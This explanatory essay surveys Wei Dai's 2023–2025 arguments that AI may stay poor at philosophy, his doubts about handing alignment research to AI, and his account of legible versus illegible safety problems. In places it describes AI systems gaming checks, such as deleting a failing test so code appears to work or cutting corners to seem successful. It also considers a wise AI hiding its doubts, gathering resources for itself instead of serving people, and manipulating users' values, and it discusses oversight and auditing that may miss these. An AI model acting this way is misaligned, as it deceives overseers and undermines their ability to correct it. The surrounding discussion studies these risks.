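# Wei Dai on AI philosophical competence and slowing AI down, 2023 to 2025

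## Philosophical competence, and why AI may lack it

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and cryptocurrency and for his long-running contributions to decision theory and AI safety. Between 2023 and 2025, in posts and comments on the discussion sites LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, he argued that AI may become very capable in science and engineering while staying poor at philosophy. He concluded that AI companies should not count on AI to finish the work of making AI safe, and that development should stop or slow down, probably for decades.

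His argument depends on four terms. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work is slightly misaligned. *Philosophical competence* is the ability to reason well about questions with no agreed method of settling them, such as whether the suffering of insects matters morally. *Metaphilosophy* is the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning should work, including how much weight to give an intuition that conflicts with a tidy theory. *Metaethics* is the study of the nature of values and morality, including whether "cruelty is wrong" states an objective fact or only expresses an attitude.

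### What Dai takes philosophy to be

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. He connects this with a familiar weakness of machine learning systems, which tend to make mistakes, usually confident ones, on inputs unlike those they learned from. People, by contrast, sometimes notice that a question is unfamiliar. When asked whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an astronomical number of people, they feel confused, and then they can start to reason.

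Philosophical reasoning is very slow, and some problems have stayed open for thousands of years. Dai thinks philosophy has been most useful for developing general methods, such as logic and the methods of science, rather than for answering individual scientific questions or checking individual mathematical claims. Metaphilosophy would similarly develop methods for answering philosophical questions.

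He contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof ends an argument, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws. No fixed number of rounds seems enough to end a philosophical argument. He models philosophy as a theoretical computer, described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit its earlier output. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and its final answer is correct, but an observer can never tell whether the current answer is final.

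Dai sees several obstacles to training an AI to imitate philosophers. He splits philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and being changed by this work in ways that affect later proposals and evaluations. Machine learning might be able to handle evaluation, and engineers could then search for the arguments that score best. He gives that some chance of working. But there is little training data for proposing ideas, and the changes inside the thinker leave no record that a machine could learn from. It would also be impossible to verify that the AI would reach the same answers as the philosophers, since nobody understands how philosophers reason.

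A commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once they kept agreeing with one another and with careful humans. Dai answered that every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems, and that nobody would test for these because nobody has thought of them yet. Another commenter objected that philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out pieces for the sciences to answer, but bad at answering anything themselves. Dai gives little argument that philosophy is a general problem-solver, saying mainly that there seems to be no reason to think it isn't.

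In an unfinished draft posted as a comment in 2025, *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, Dai explained which philosophical problems he has in mind. He puts these two at the centre because they bear on what it means for an AI to share someone's values or to help that person at all. Readers of LessWrong might expect him to name decision theory or the probability puzzles that involve copying and forgetting, but those are relatively technical, and one might reasonably hope for AI's help with them.

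If a person knows that their values are uncertain and wants to think them through, an AI can keep them safe, gather resources and let them think. Dai doubts that most people are like this. He thinks competition for status drives much of human morality, sometimes to absurd lengths. His example is filial piety in China, which grew more extreme until people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make broth for a sick parent. He argues that giving godlike power to people whose values drift in this way could be as catastrophic as a takeover by misaligned AI, because in both cases essentially random values would shape the universe.

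He also complained that alignment researchers, who are cautious about other philosophical questions, announce a metaethical position and build on it. One commenter who believes there are no objective moral facts replied that he shared the practical worry, since some ways of reflecting on one's values are plainly bad even if no single way is correct. The reply mostly supports Dai, because powerful, unreflective people would be dangerous even if metaethics were solved. Dai still fears, though, that a researcher who assumes the wrong theory will make the danger worse.

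### Why so few people work on it

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, which Dai posted on 1 September 2023, is partly autobiographical. He became interested in science at about 10, the philosophy of science at 15, probability at 20, decision theory at 25 and metaphilosophy at 35. He reached each new subject by asking where the previous one came from. Each step seemed obvious to him, yet he estimated that 90 to 99% of the people who had come that far did not take it. At 45 he was asking why he was nearly alone in his interest in metaphilosophy. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk that he could find and had not heard anyone mention it.

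Dai describes four people in AI safety without naming them, because most of what he knew came from private conversations. Person A expects the first very capable AI to gain a large lead and, if it is aligned, to quickly make digital copies of human minds that can handle the philosophy. Person B has an idea for making AI philosophically competent but is too busy to write it up. Person C keeps metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things. Person D thinks the problem is important and neglected but is better suited to getting AI to follow its users' intentions. None of the four was working mainly on the problem, though four acquaintances are a small sample. Person A's answer relied on a forecast, and nobody else could examine Person B's idea.

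The longest reply came from Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture. He argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they get regular feedback from reality. Physicists build particle accelerators for this reason, and he thought philosophers should look for an equivalent, such as founding an institution or a company. He expected to clear up more of his own philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. Leahy also doubted that there is a correct metaphilosophy to find, just as he believed there are no correct preferences. He suggested that people may make up their ways of philosophising from their instincts and surroundings.

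Dai accepted the last point as a real possibility and wished more people would study it. He conceded less on feedback, asking which philosophical questions Leahy expected a company to clarify and who had ever succeeded that way. Leahy replied that the work had sharpened his practical judgement and his sense of his own values. In a later exchange with someone who took Leahy's side, Dai suggested that a lack of quick, clear feedback may be what makes a problem philosophical. For example, no experiment shows what a person should value for its own sake, and none supports the view that such questions have only arbitrary answers.

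This last reply is strong against the claim that philosophy without feedback is worthless, but it does little against the more modest claim that such philosophy often goes wrong. Dai does not really dispute the modest claim, since he says that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often cannot recognise the good. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A nearly infallible predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Many professional philosophers would take both boxes, and Dai counts this against them. He wants a theory of how philosophical reasoning should ideally work, so that AI could improve on human philosophers and people who accept the theory would have reason to trust the AI. But the two-boxers have arguments too, and there is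 no agreed method for showing them wrong, so Dai has to rely on the kind of judgement whose reliability is in question.

### Hands and philosophy

Dai's best-known statement of the worry is an analogy in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, posted in January 2024. He noted that image generators could produce beautiful landscapes but still draw hands with six fingers or two thumbs. An AI civilisation might similarly have excellent technology but badly flawed philosophy.

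He collected the usual explanations for why image models draw hands badly. Hands take many poses and touch many objects, a flat picture hides part of the hand, most hands in training images are tiny, and hands are a small share of the data. Developers had known of the problem since at least 2022, but the fixes he tried were crude. He could run a separate program afterwards to repair the hands, or tell the model to avoid hands, which oddly made the remaining ones look better. He still expected the problem to be solved eventually, because the remedies were obvious. He then compared it with philosophy.

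| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data | Scarce; most examples are small or partly hidden | Scarce, amid much unhelpful text labelled "philosophy" |
| Share of all training data | Low | Low |
| Making more good data | Easy: take more photographs | Neither quick nor easy |
| Explicit understanding | Good; anatomy holds no deep mystery | Poor |
| Judging the result | Most people spot a bad hand at once | Hard, even for philosophers |

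The top two rows are the shared difficulties. The other three are the remedies, and only hands have them.

The last row matters most, because without a way to judge results nobody can select good data or tell whether training has helped. Philosophers from different traditions may not recognise each other's work as philosophy. A follower of Jacques Derrida and an analytic philosopher would grade the same answer in opposite ways, so a developer who hires graders from only one school gets an AI that follows that school.

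John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, questioned the analogy, suggesting that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands and that people are quicker to notice a wrong hand. Dai replied that a human artist who could paint such landscapes would at least get the number of fingers right, so the AI's skills were lopsided compared with a person's. Another commenter asked whether "scarce data" meant that good philosophy exists in quantity but is hard to pick out, or that people have no clear idea of what good philosophy is. Dai said he was unsure and gave some credence to each. A careful editor could help only in the first case, because in the second there would be nothing to pick out.

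### Would competence come by default?

The most searching criticism came from a commenter who questioned nearly every premise at length. The commenter asked why AI would not pick up philosophical competence by default, from the existing literature and from human ratings of its answers. Dai had already given most of an answer in his table, where he counted the literature as poor material and the ratings as unreliable, but this shows only that the usual method might fail. He replied directly that he was "pretty uncertain" on many of these points, and that the uncertainty itself leaves plenty of room for risk.

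The commenter also thought that an AI might hide its deception from users, but that people would notice if it were bad at philosophy. They would not hand power to a system they knew to be incompetent, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that cannot do mathematics. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because bad philosophy can be persuasive and is harder to check than bad mathematics. Dai said that almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy in early 2024, but he feared that many more people might if the systems came to seem better than they were, and that it could be hard to talk them out of it. Trust has grown since. The philosopher Daniel Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, described a year of discussion about academics who were embracing AI in their research, though he is sceptical that they are right to do so.

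The third criticism was that Dai had picked out one case of a general problem, and that researchers should work on the general problem. Training on human approval rewards whatever looks good to the raters, and a bad economic policy can look good just as a bad philosophical argument can. Dai replied that the world can probably recover from bad economic policies. That explains why philosophical errors deserve more worry, but it doesn't answer the advice to work on the general problem, since a reliable way to reward honest and competent answers might help with philosophy too.

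When asked what would go wrong, Dai named three harms. First, the plan to have AI systems do the research needed to align more capable ones would fail. Second, technology would keep advancing faster than philosophy, so people would lack the wisdom to handle it. For example, he imagined believers rushing to use a technique that permanently fixed their values, to prove their loyalty to a religion or an ideology. Third, developers would optimise AIs for persuasion, leaving people with no defence against bad philosophical arguments designed to manipulate them. Only the first harm requires anyone to ask an AI for philosophy.

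### Evidence since 2024

Image generators got much better at hands, as Dai had expected. In a note added in 2025, he reported that leading models still could not count the fingers in a picture. Shown an image with eight fingers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. These results neither contradict Dai's view of philosophy nor support it, because he did not mean the analogy to extend to the improvement in hands.

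Mathematics is a better test of his expectation that progress will be uneven. AI systems have now proved major open theorems. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, so a system can make many attempts and keep the ones that work. Dai argued in 2019 that nothing settles philosophical arguments the way proofs settle mathematical ones. So he would predict rapid progress in mathematics.

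An optimist would predict it too. If skill at proof comes from a general ability to reason, AI may get better at philosophy as it gets better at proof. Telling the two views apart would require measuring how good AI has become at philosophy, and Dai started from the problem that there is no accepted way to measure this.

### The replies of 2026

The fullest optimistic case comes from the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even AIs that fall short would probably get closer than people do. He rates current systems above most undergraduates and below doctoral students. His main argument is that evolution produced minds that know some philosophy without ever selecting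 for correct views on questions like Newcomb's problem, so developers who aim directly at philosophical competence should do at least as well.

Bentham's Bulldog gives the Sleeping Beauty problem as an example of a philosophical question whose answer he claims to know. In the problem, a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, remembers no earlier waking, and must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. His answer is one third. In another discussion that spring, a LessWrong commenter cited people's stubborn attachment to that same answer as an example of how philosophers get stuck.

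He also describes two practical schemes. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the improved AIs grade the next generation, and so on. Each grader must therefore recognise philosophy better than its own. People can often do this. It is easier, for example, to see that Derek Parfit was a great moral philosopher than to write like him. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, doubted in a podcast with the author that such repeated grading would work well enough. The miscounted fingers are a small reason for the same doubt. By 2025 AI could draw a decent hand, but leading models could not count the fingers on one, so the ability to judge something does not always come before the ability to produce it.

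The other scheme comes from the AI researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable AIs with different rules of reasoning, with some, for example, relying more on intuition and others more on simplicity. They would see which rules did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then put the philosophical questions to the AIs that used those rules. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about the rest. Dai had raised much the same objection in June 2023. He argued that people understand the methods of science far better than those of philosophy, and that the two do not look alike, so he found it "suspicious" that the same AI techniques should happen to suit both.

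The Oxford logician Timothy Williamson would deny that philosophy and science differ so much. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post of April 2026, describes his view that philosophy is a science like the others, no further from physics than some sciences are from each other, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If so, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post still says Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter asked why, if philosophy is just another science, it has nothing comparable to formal logic in mathematics or Solomonoff induction, an idealised mathematical account of learning from evidence.

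Even if Williamson is right that philosophy is an ordinary science, it could still be among the last sciences that AI masters. Results are easier to check in some sciences than in others, and AI improves most where checking is easy.

A follower of Ludwig Wittgenstein could be optimistic for the opposite reason. If philosophical problems are mostly confusions about how words work, a language model is already equipped to resolve many of them, because it has learned from an enormous record of how people use words. This argument is least convincing for the questions Dai cares about most, because someone who has cleared up every confusion about the word "good" still has to decide what to do with a great deal of power.

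Dai returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with Moorhouse for Forethought. By then his concern also covered strategic competence, meaning the ability to choose well among consequential courses of action, such as whether and when to build a technology. The two discussed whether the wisdom of the leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical answers or whether well-designed institutions would be enough, in which case much of the dispute could be less urgent.

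## His doubts about having AI do alignment research

### OpenAI's plan

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that its existing methods would not be enough, because they depend on people supervising the AI. It aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it with vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems step by step. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

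The automated researcher would have to be aligned first. To do this, OpenAI planned to have AI systems help people judge work too hard for people to judge alone. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI called the whole task "fundamentally a machine learning problem", but Dai thinks a large part of it is philosophy.

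OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike moved to Anthropic, which makes Claude. In January 2026 he described AI doing much of the alignment testing there, with Anthropic's researchers devising the remedies. An auditing AI tries to lure a model into misbehaving, for example by making it a shopping assistant on the dark web, and another AI judges the result. Leike called this very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far. He also reported that fairly simple additions to training had almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

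Dai was not reassured. Soon afterwards, AI agents on Moltbook, a social network made for them, posted what looked like evil plots. The blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether they were only role-playing. Dai doubted that role-playing explained the posts away, since he did not expect a company to deliberately exempt playing villains when it trained and tested its models. He concluded that the companies' methods were far from robust, even to changes in circumstances that were easy to foresee.

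### The challenge to Leike

Leike had made his case before the team existed, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). The argument relies heavily on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Reviewing a scientific paper, for instance, takes far less time than doing the research. If the same is true of alignment research, people can let AI do the work and reject what is bad.

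Leike's preferred method, recursive reward modelling, extends this idea. People judge an AI's work with help from AI assistants they have already trained on easier tasks. Each round of training is meant to let people supervise something harder. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Daniel Filan (2023) says Leike spent four years at the AI company DeepMind working on this method and on training AI with human feedback.

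Dai came across the essay in July 2023 and questioned Leike in the comments on *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*, a post that linked to it. Dai argued that if alignment research involves philosophical problems, automating it requires automating philosophy too. Otherwise, he said, either progress will have to wait for human philosophers or the world will move ahead without them.

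Leike largely accepted the premise. He was less optimistic about AI's help with philosophy than with technical research, because philosophy is harder to evaluate. He could easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that was very persuasive and very hard to refute. This is a considerable concession, since his essay depends on evaluation being the easy part.

Dai then asked Leike how likely training AI to do philosophy was to work well, to clearly fail, or to seem to work while people accepted persuasive but wrong arguments. Leike gave no figures in the thread.

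Dai worries about hidden failure because people would build on the bad philosophy. OpenAI had said that a solution must come with evidence and arguments that convince machine learning and safety researchers, but if the arguments are wrong, convincing the experts may only spread the mistake. Dai thinks people readily accept bad philosophical ideas but have "some mysterious way" of making progress together over the long run. AI could make people more gullible and disrupt whatever eventually corrects them.

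Even an obvious failure can be dangerous if it becomes obvious too late. Dai fears that by the time a company notices, AI may match or exceed people at everything except philosophy. Technology would then be moving very fast, and only human philosophers, working at their usual pace, could answer the questions it raised. He suggested that developers train AI simultaneously on every kind of reasoning that alignment research needs, instead of leaving philosophy until last, so that they would see early if that skill was lagging. This would help with obvious failure, though Dai said he would still worry about the hidden kind.

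Leike also argued that the list of new philosophical problems people must solve to avoid the worst misalignment is probably short. He counted much of decision theory as an ordinary AI skill, and thought that questions about which beings matter morally could wait, at least for someone who cares most about the very long-term future. Dai replied that a short list can still be a big problem, and that nobody can be sure the long-term view is right. He added that AIs will soon make persuasive arguments that they deserve legal rights, and doubted that the public would accept being told to ignore the question for now.

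He also listed problems that arise even for an AI that is only an assistant: whether it should always defer to its user or to the company on ethical questions, when the company's interests may override the user's, and what it means to help someone whose goals are confused. Developers answer these questions in some way whenever they train an assistant, even if they haven't thought about them. But many of the answers can be provisional, and Leike's point was about which ones people have to get right to avoid catastrophe.

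### Questions for Anthropic

In January 2024 Dai discussed the same subject with Evan Hubinger, whose team at Anthropic tests the company's safety methods for weaknesses. Another commenter had complained that language models were decent at programming but terrible at philosophy, and so sped up AI progress more than alignment. Hubinger was not sure that philosophy mattered much for alignment. He thought the short-term task was mostly to avoid locking in decisions that would stop people from doing better philosophy later.

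Dai asked when AI's philosophical competence would become important, and whether Anthropic or any other company would make a major effort to improve it before then. Hubinger answered the first question, saying it would matter once AIs were doing most of the philosophical work that affects decisions, probably around the time they took over most of AI development. He could also imagine people continuing to do the philosophy themselves because they were better at it. Dai thought this would be a disaster, because philosophy would fall even further behind technology.

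Hubinger thought such a period would be short, because he found it hard to imagine AIs staying worse than people at philosophy for long. Dai asked how anyone would know that the AIs had become better at philosophy and not just more persuasive. Hubinger said the companies were concerned about persuasion and had many ideas, but he did not think anyone had "a legitimately good plan".

They also discussed whether an AI might be suffering during training. Hubinger proposed promising to help any AI that came forward with clear evidence, perhaps by giving it a signal to send that it knew about but had never been trained to use. Dai could not see how the AI would know whether it was suffering. People do not understand what pain is, and a model that has learned to imitate people in pain might send the signal whether or not it feels anything. This practical safety measure therefore depends on an unsolved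 philosophical problem.

In March 2024 Dai remarked that companies were building systems that are hard for people to oversee, but were not deploying the oversight methods that researchers had proposed for them. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* describes a similar situation. People label behaviour as good or bad during training, sometimes with a chatbot's help, and human researchers then test for problems. The post warns that this approach will not keep up as AI improves. Anthropic's automated audits go further, but they look for misbehaviour that another AI can recognise, and a subtle philosophical error may not look like misbehaviour.

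### Rolling your own metaethics

Some of Dai's doubts about AI concern the people who would supervise it. *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics*, posted on 12 November 2025, begins with a story from his internship in the cryptography department of a large software company. Someone in another department had rejected the standard advice to use an established method and had invented their own pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should look random to anyone without its secret key.

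The department had three full-time cryptographers, but none specialised in breaking this kind of system, so Dai's boss gave the job to him, though he was an intern and had no experience of it either. He quickly found a way to predict the generator's future output from its past output, and the inventor gave up. Cryptographers have so many experiences like this that "don't roll your own crypto" is a rule of the profession. They learn that feeling sure that a design is secure is poor evidence that it is.

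Dai would like alignment researchers to learn the same lesson about philosophy, but he sees two obstacles. Critics of a philosophical theory rarely find a clean attack like the one he found. They can usually show at most that the theory has some strange implication, which a determined believer can accept. Philosophy also has no standard library of trusted answers to use instead. Dai says he has tried many times to make people less confident in their philosophical ideas and almost always failed, which is one reason he is more pessimistic about AI than most people who worry about it.

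In the comments he explained how a metaethical mistake could ruin an AI design. If there are objective moral truths, an AI that serves human values has the wrong goal. For example, if people are badly wrong about how to treat animals, it will help them do wrong more efficiently. It would then be better to build an AI that works out the moral truths and follows them.

If there are no such truths, the AI told to find them may still settle on an answer that is only a product of its training, and then override what people want because of it. In that case, it would have been better to design the AI to serve human values.

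Dai also gave a subtler example, the view that moral statements only express attitudes. He takes this view to mean that people cannot be wrong about their values, so a developer who holds it has little reason to make AI help people think about them. If people can be wrong, they will not get the help they need. Dai suspects that many researchers have no explicit theory but assume something like this view by ignoring the question.

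Dai's first suggestion is that developers avoid relying entirely on one theory. He wants researchers to look for designs that would turn out acceptably under every plausible position, and to explain why they would. If they can't find one, he says they should tell company leaders, governments and the public so plainly.

One commenter objected that the advice suits software engineers but not cryptographers, who would never invent anything if they followed it, and that LessWrong is more like the community of cryptographers. Dai pointed to a footnote in his post, which says he has nothing against new metaethical ideas, only against being so confident in one that you build something highly consequential on it. This answers most of the objection. But cryptographers trust a new method after long review and broad agreement, and metaethicists have reviewed their ideas at length without agreeing. Applied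 strictly, the advice may rule out anything that depends on a metaethical view.

Another commenter denied that disagreement should make people less confident, because they can ask where each side's intuitions come from and discount those with a suspicious origin. For example, societies reward strong beliefs about right and wrong, so people might feel that morality is objective even if it isn't. This is reasonable, but someone who believes in moral truths can also look for an unflattering explanation of the sceptic's intuitions, and then the two sides will disagree about these explanations.

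A third commenter had been trying for at least a couple of years to understand why arguments like Dai's convince so few people. The commenter's best guess was that people expect AI to solve alignment for them, including the philosophy. If so, the plan to automate alignment research also makes it easier for researchers not to worry about their own philosophical mistakes.

### An engineering company without physicists

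Dai traces some of this confidence to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to found the field of AI alignment. In a comment listing lasting mistakes that he attributes to Yudkowsky's influence, Dai includes the early plan to race to build a safe AI first. Another is treating metaethics as solved and decision theory as the most important open philosophical problem. He also lists the belief that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs but philosophical problems are not very hard, so alignment researchers could solve them along the way. Dai admits that he may not have argued hard enough against these ideas, because he benefited from them when his own work on decision theory became central to the field.

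One critic replied that academic philosophers had lacked the right tools, and that theoretical computer science now makes the old problems tractable. Another thought that turning the problems into mathematics would remove whatever made people care about them. Decision theory gives some support to both views, because mathematics has made its questions much more precise but philosophers still disagree about the answers.

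Dai also compared AI companies to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only professional philosopher he knew of on an alignment team was Amanda Askell at Anthropic. A philosopher who had moved into AI safety told him that Anthropic had at least a few more. The philosopher Toby Ord added that there was little demand for philosophical work in the field, and that companies probably wouldn't use it unless its author also put a lot of effort into meeting the right people and persuading them.

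Dai acknowledges that the comparison is unfair in one way, because a fusion company can hire someone who knows the relevant physics, but nobody knows the relevant ethics. He thinks this makes the situation worse. It also means that hiring philosophers would not fix the problem, since they could tell the engineers which questions are open but would disagree about the answers.

### Can an AI be both aligned and good at philosophy?

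Dai worries that AI may not be good enough at philosophy, but in a short post on the EA Forum he also argued that an AI that is good enough may be harder to align.

Dai argues that a good alignment researcher needs a correct understanding of what values are. Nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent researcher, human or AI, should be uncertain about it. But some of the theories worth taking seriously imply that an AI should not simply serve people. If there are objective moral truths, the AI should perhaps follow those when people get them wrong. If someone's real values are whatever they would endorse after ideal reflection, the AI may have real values of its own, and they may differ from ours. An AI that gives these theories any weight cannot be certain that it should be aligned with humans.

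Dai assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does. He thinks a wise person who was very uncertain about philosophy would gather resources, avoid moral catastrophes and wait until they understood more. A wise AI might do the same for itself instead of serving us.

He concludes that alignment training may make an AI worse at philosophy. It could push the AI towards whatever metaethical view makes obedience look safest, such as a firm belief that there are no moral truths. The AI might profess uncertainty in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and hide them. Dai had only recently thought of the argument and was unsure how much weight to give it, but it made him less hopeful about building AIs that are both aligned and wise.

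The argument is strongest against *complete* certainty that serving people is right, and a safe AI may not need such certainty. People keep promises, and soldiers obey civilian governments, without being sure that the theory behind their duty is correct. An uncertain AI also has a reason to accept correction, because its training may have given it bad values that it cannot detect on its own. Dai would answer that people are not very good at philosophy or strategy, so an AI that surpassed them would often be accepting correction from people who were wrong. This worry is serious if the AI knows it is wiser than we are, but much less serious if it only suspects so.

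A commenter questioned whether one system has to do everything. One AI could study philosophy without any sense of itself as an agent, another could use the results to plan for human institutions, and others could just follow instructions. The commenter was unsure whether this would remove the conflict. Some system or person would still have to decide what to do if the philosophical AI reported that people were making a terrible mistake.

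### Leaving the philosophy for later

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gave a more hopeful account in a January 2026 essay. He sees philosophy as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as deciding whether "dishonest" applies to a new kind of advertising. AIs will have to do this constantly. There may be no objectively right way to do it, so he wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, extending our concepts in ways we would endorse.

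Carlsmith divides the task into making AI capable of such philosophy and getting it to use that ability. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable by default, and thinks the remaining problem is mainly eliciting good work from a system that could do it. He admits that this may be especially hard in philosophy, and above all in ethics, where there are never results to check.

Carlsmith and Dai differ most over timing. By definition, an AI that is better than people at everything is better at philosophy. Dai is worried about the systems that come before it, which may be excellent at engineering but poor at philosophy. Carlsmith accepts that it could matter how early AIs become good at philosophy, especially those that do safety work.

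Carlsmith is more persuasive on how much philosophy people need at the start. You don't need a theory of ethics to know that an AI should not kill everyone or copy itself out of the company's control. Many philosophical mistakes are also recoverable, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. So he would first build AIs that reliably avoid blatant misbehaviour, and use them to help with the finer questions. He makes an exception for manipulation. An AI much smarter than us could influence us in ways we do not understand, and it would have to judge which of them we would object to. People will be exposed to such influence while they are still using AI to do alignment research.

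The philosopher who corrected Dai about Anthropic's staff also favours leaving the hard questions until later. He expects companies to build assistants that accept correction and have no philosophical views to impose. Such assistants could lay out every position in a debate, the objections to it, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers can spend a lifetime on a small part of such a debate, and they make errors that later philosophers have to find.

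Having an AI map the arguments would be a real help, particularly with those that fail because someone overlooked an old objection. Dai replied that the map grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it a given problem requires. An AI with poor judgement might explore the wrong parts, or produce more than anyone could read. And philosophers who have read all the same arguments still disagree. He expects many people to be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions as well, because new technology is raising urgent questions.

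Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is about the same handover. People could keep making the decisions that AIs are bad at, such as strategic choices, and leave the rest to the AIs. But this may eventually become too slow to be competitive. The AIs would then have to ensure that handing over even more work went well, and people cannot effectively check how well they are doing that.

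In a 2026 comment, Dai distinguished two ways that handing alignment research to AI could go wrong. The AI may not try very hard, because it cares more about appearing to succeed. Or it may try hard and make innocent mistakes, because it isn't good enough at the difficult problems. He suspects innocent mistakes are the greater danger. People can already see AI cutting corners on everyday tasks, and he thinks this contributes to the public's dislike of AI, so companies have a reason to fix the corner-cutting. If they do, they may have AIs that seem well aligned and sincerely offer solutions to hard alignment problems that may look right to the AIs as well as to us.

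## Safety problems that decision-makers do not recognise

If an AI's solution to an alignment problem is subtly wrong, the people in charge may deploy it without knowing that the problem is still unsolved. Dai generalised this worry in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (4 November 2025). Dai calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and government policymakers understand it, and so are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let anyone else deploy it, while the problem looks unsolved. A problem is *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so there is a high risk that they will deploy the AI before the problem is solved.

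Dai says legibility is a spectrum and that he uses two categories for simplicity. Legibility also depends on the audience. One commenter gave the example of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over a world that AI increasingly runs. Some experts find this danger obvious, while others think it disappears once AI is aligned.

The idea came to Dai as he woke up that morning. He had felt inexplicably bad when he heard that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, though he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field. He realised that he wanted them to work on illegible problems, and to start by making those problems legible. A commenter suggested that Carlsmith could do this by explaining the problems to Anthropic's staff, and Dai hoped he would.

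### The argument

1. Leaders hold back an AI while problems they understand look unsolved.
2. Solving those problems therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders do not understand.
4. So work on legible problems does little to prevent a catastrophe and may even make one more likely, much like work on making AI more capable.

Dai concludes that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He would prioritise this over solving illegible problems directly, because even a researcher who succeeded would struggle to get a company to use the solution while its leaders did not recognise the problem.

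Suppose the legible problems will take five years to solve and the illegible ones twenty, and leaders will deploy AI as soon as the legible ones look solved. Suppose also that extra researchers arrive.

| What the extra researchers do | Leaders deploy in | Work left on illegible problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 5 | 15 years |
| Cut the legible problems from five years to three | Year 3 | 17 years |
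| Cut the illegible problems from twenty years to eighteen | Year 5 | 13 years |
| Get leaders to understand the illegible problems before year 5 | Year 20 | None |

Finding those solutions in three years instead of five adds no safety, because leaders would have waited for them anyway, and it leaves two fewer years to work on everything else.

This result depends on the first premise. Suppose instead that competition forces leaders to deploy in year four whatever happens. The legible problems are then solved in time with extra help, but are still a year from a solution at deployment without it. The illegible problems are sixteen years from a solution either way, so the extra work helps and does no harm.

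Even if leaders do wait, the two lost years may not matter much, since the illegible problems remain unsolved in both year three and year five. The loss is serious only if partial progress on these problems makes the AI safer, or if someone would have used the time to make leaders understand them.

Dai added in the comments that the value of working on a problem can change. Once leaders understand the problem, solving it brings deployment forward, which is harmful if other problems are still hidden. He thinks organisations should be ready to change direction when that happens instead of carrying on from habit.

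### What leaders see and what they miss

When commenters asked for examples of legible problems, Dai named some that hold back releases. He suggested that the most legible problem for Elon Musk's company xAI is probably "wokeness". Most other companies, he said, would not release a model that said it wanted to cause human extinction or that helped terrorists build biological weapons.

At first Wei Dai avoided giving examples of illegible problems, because most readers would not understand a problem that seemed real to him, or would deny that it was one, and the discussion would be about the example. So many people asked for examples that on 9 November he published a list of problems he had tried to make more legible over the years. They range from the foundations of probability to the economics of a world with very advanced AI, and include AI's weakness at philosophy.

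One such problem is that AI may manipulate what people value, deliberately or not. For example, an assistant that tries to please its users might gradually change what they care about. They would then approve of the change because they would judge it by their new values. A company can test whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon, but there is no agreed test for whether a conversation changed someone's values legitimately. Dai thinks that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. He expects solving it to take at least several decades, judging by comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

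Another problem is that status influences morality, which Dai illustrated with the extremes of filial piety in China. An AI could faithfully serve values that people hold mainly because those values win them admiration. Its makers would see satisfied users and an obedient system, so they would have no reason to delay it.

Dai also worries that AI might give someone it serves control of a space colony or a vast virtual world, and that this power might corrupt them or reveal what they were like all along. Testing the AI would not uncover this danger, because the fault would be in the person.

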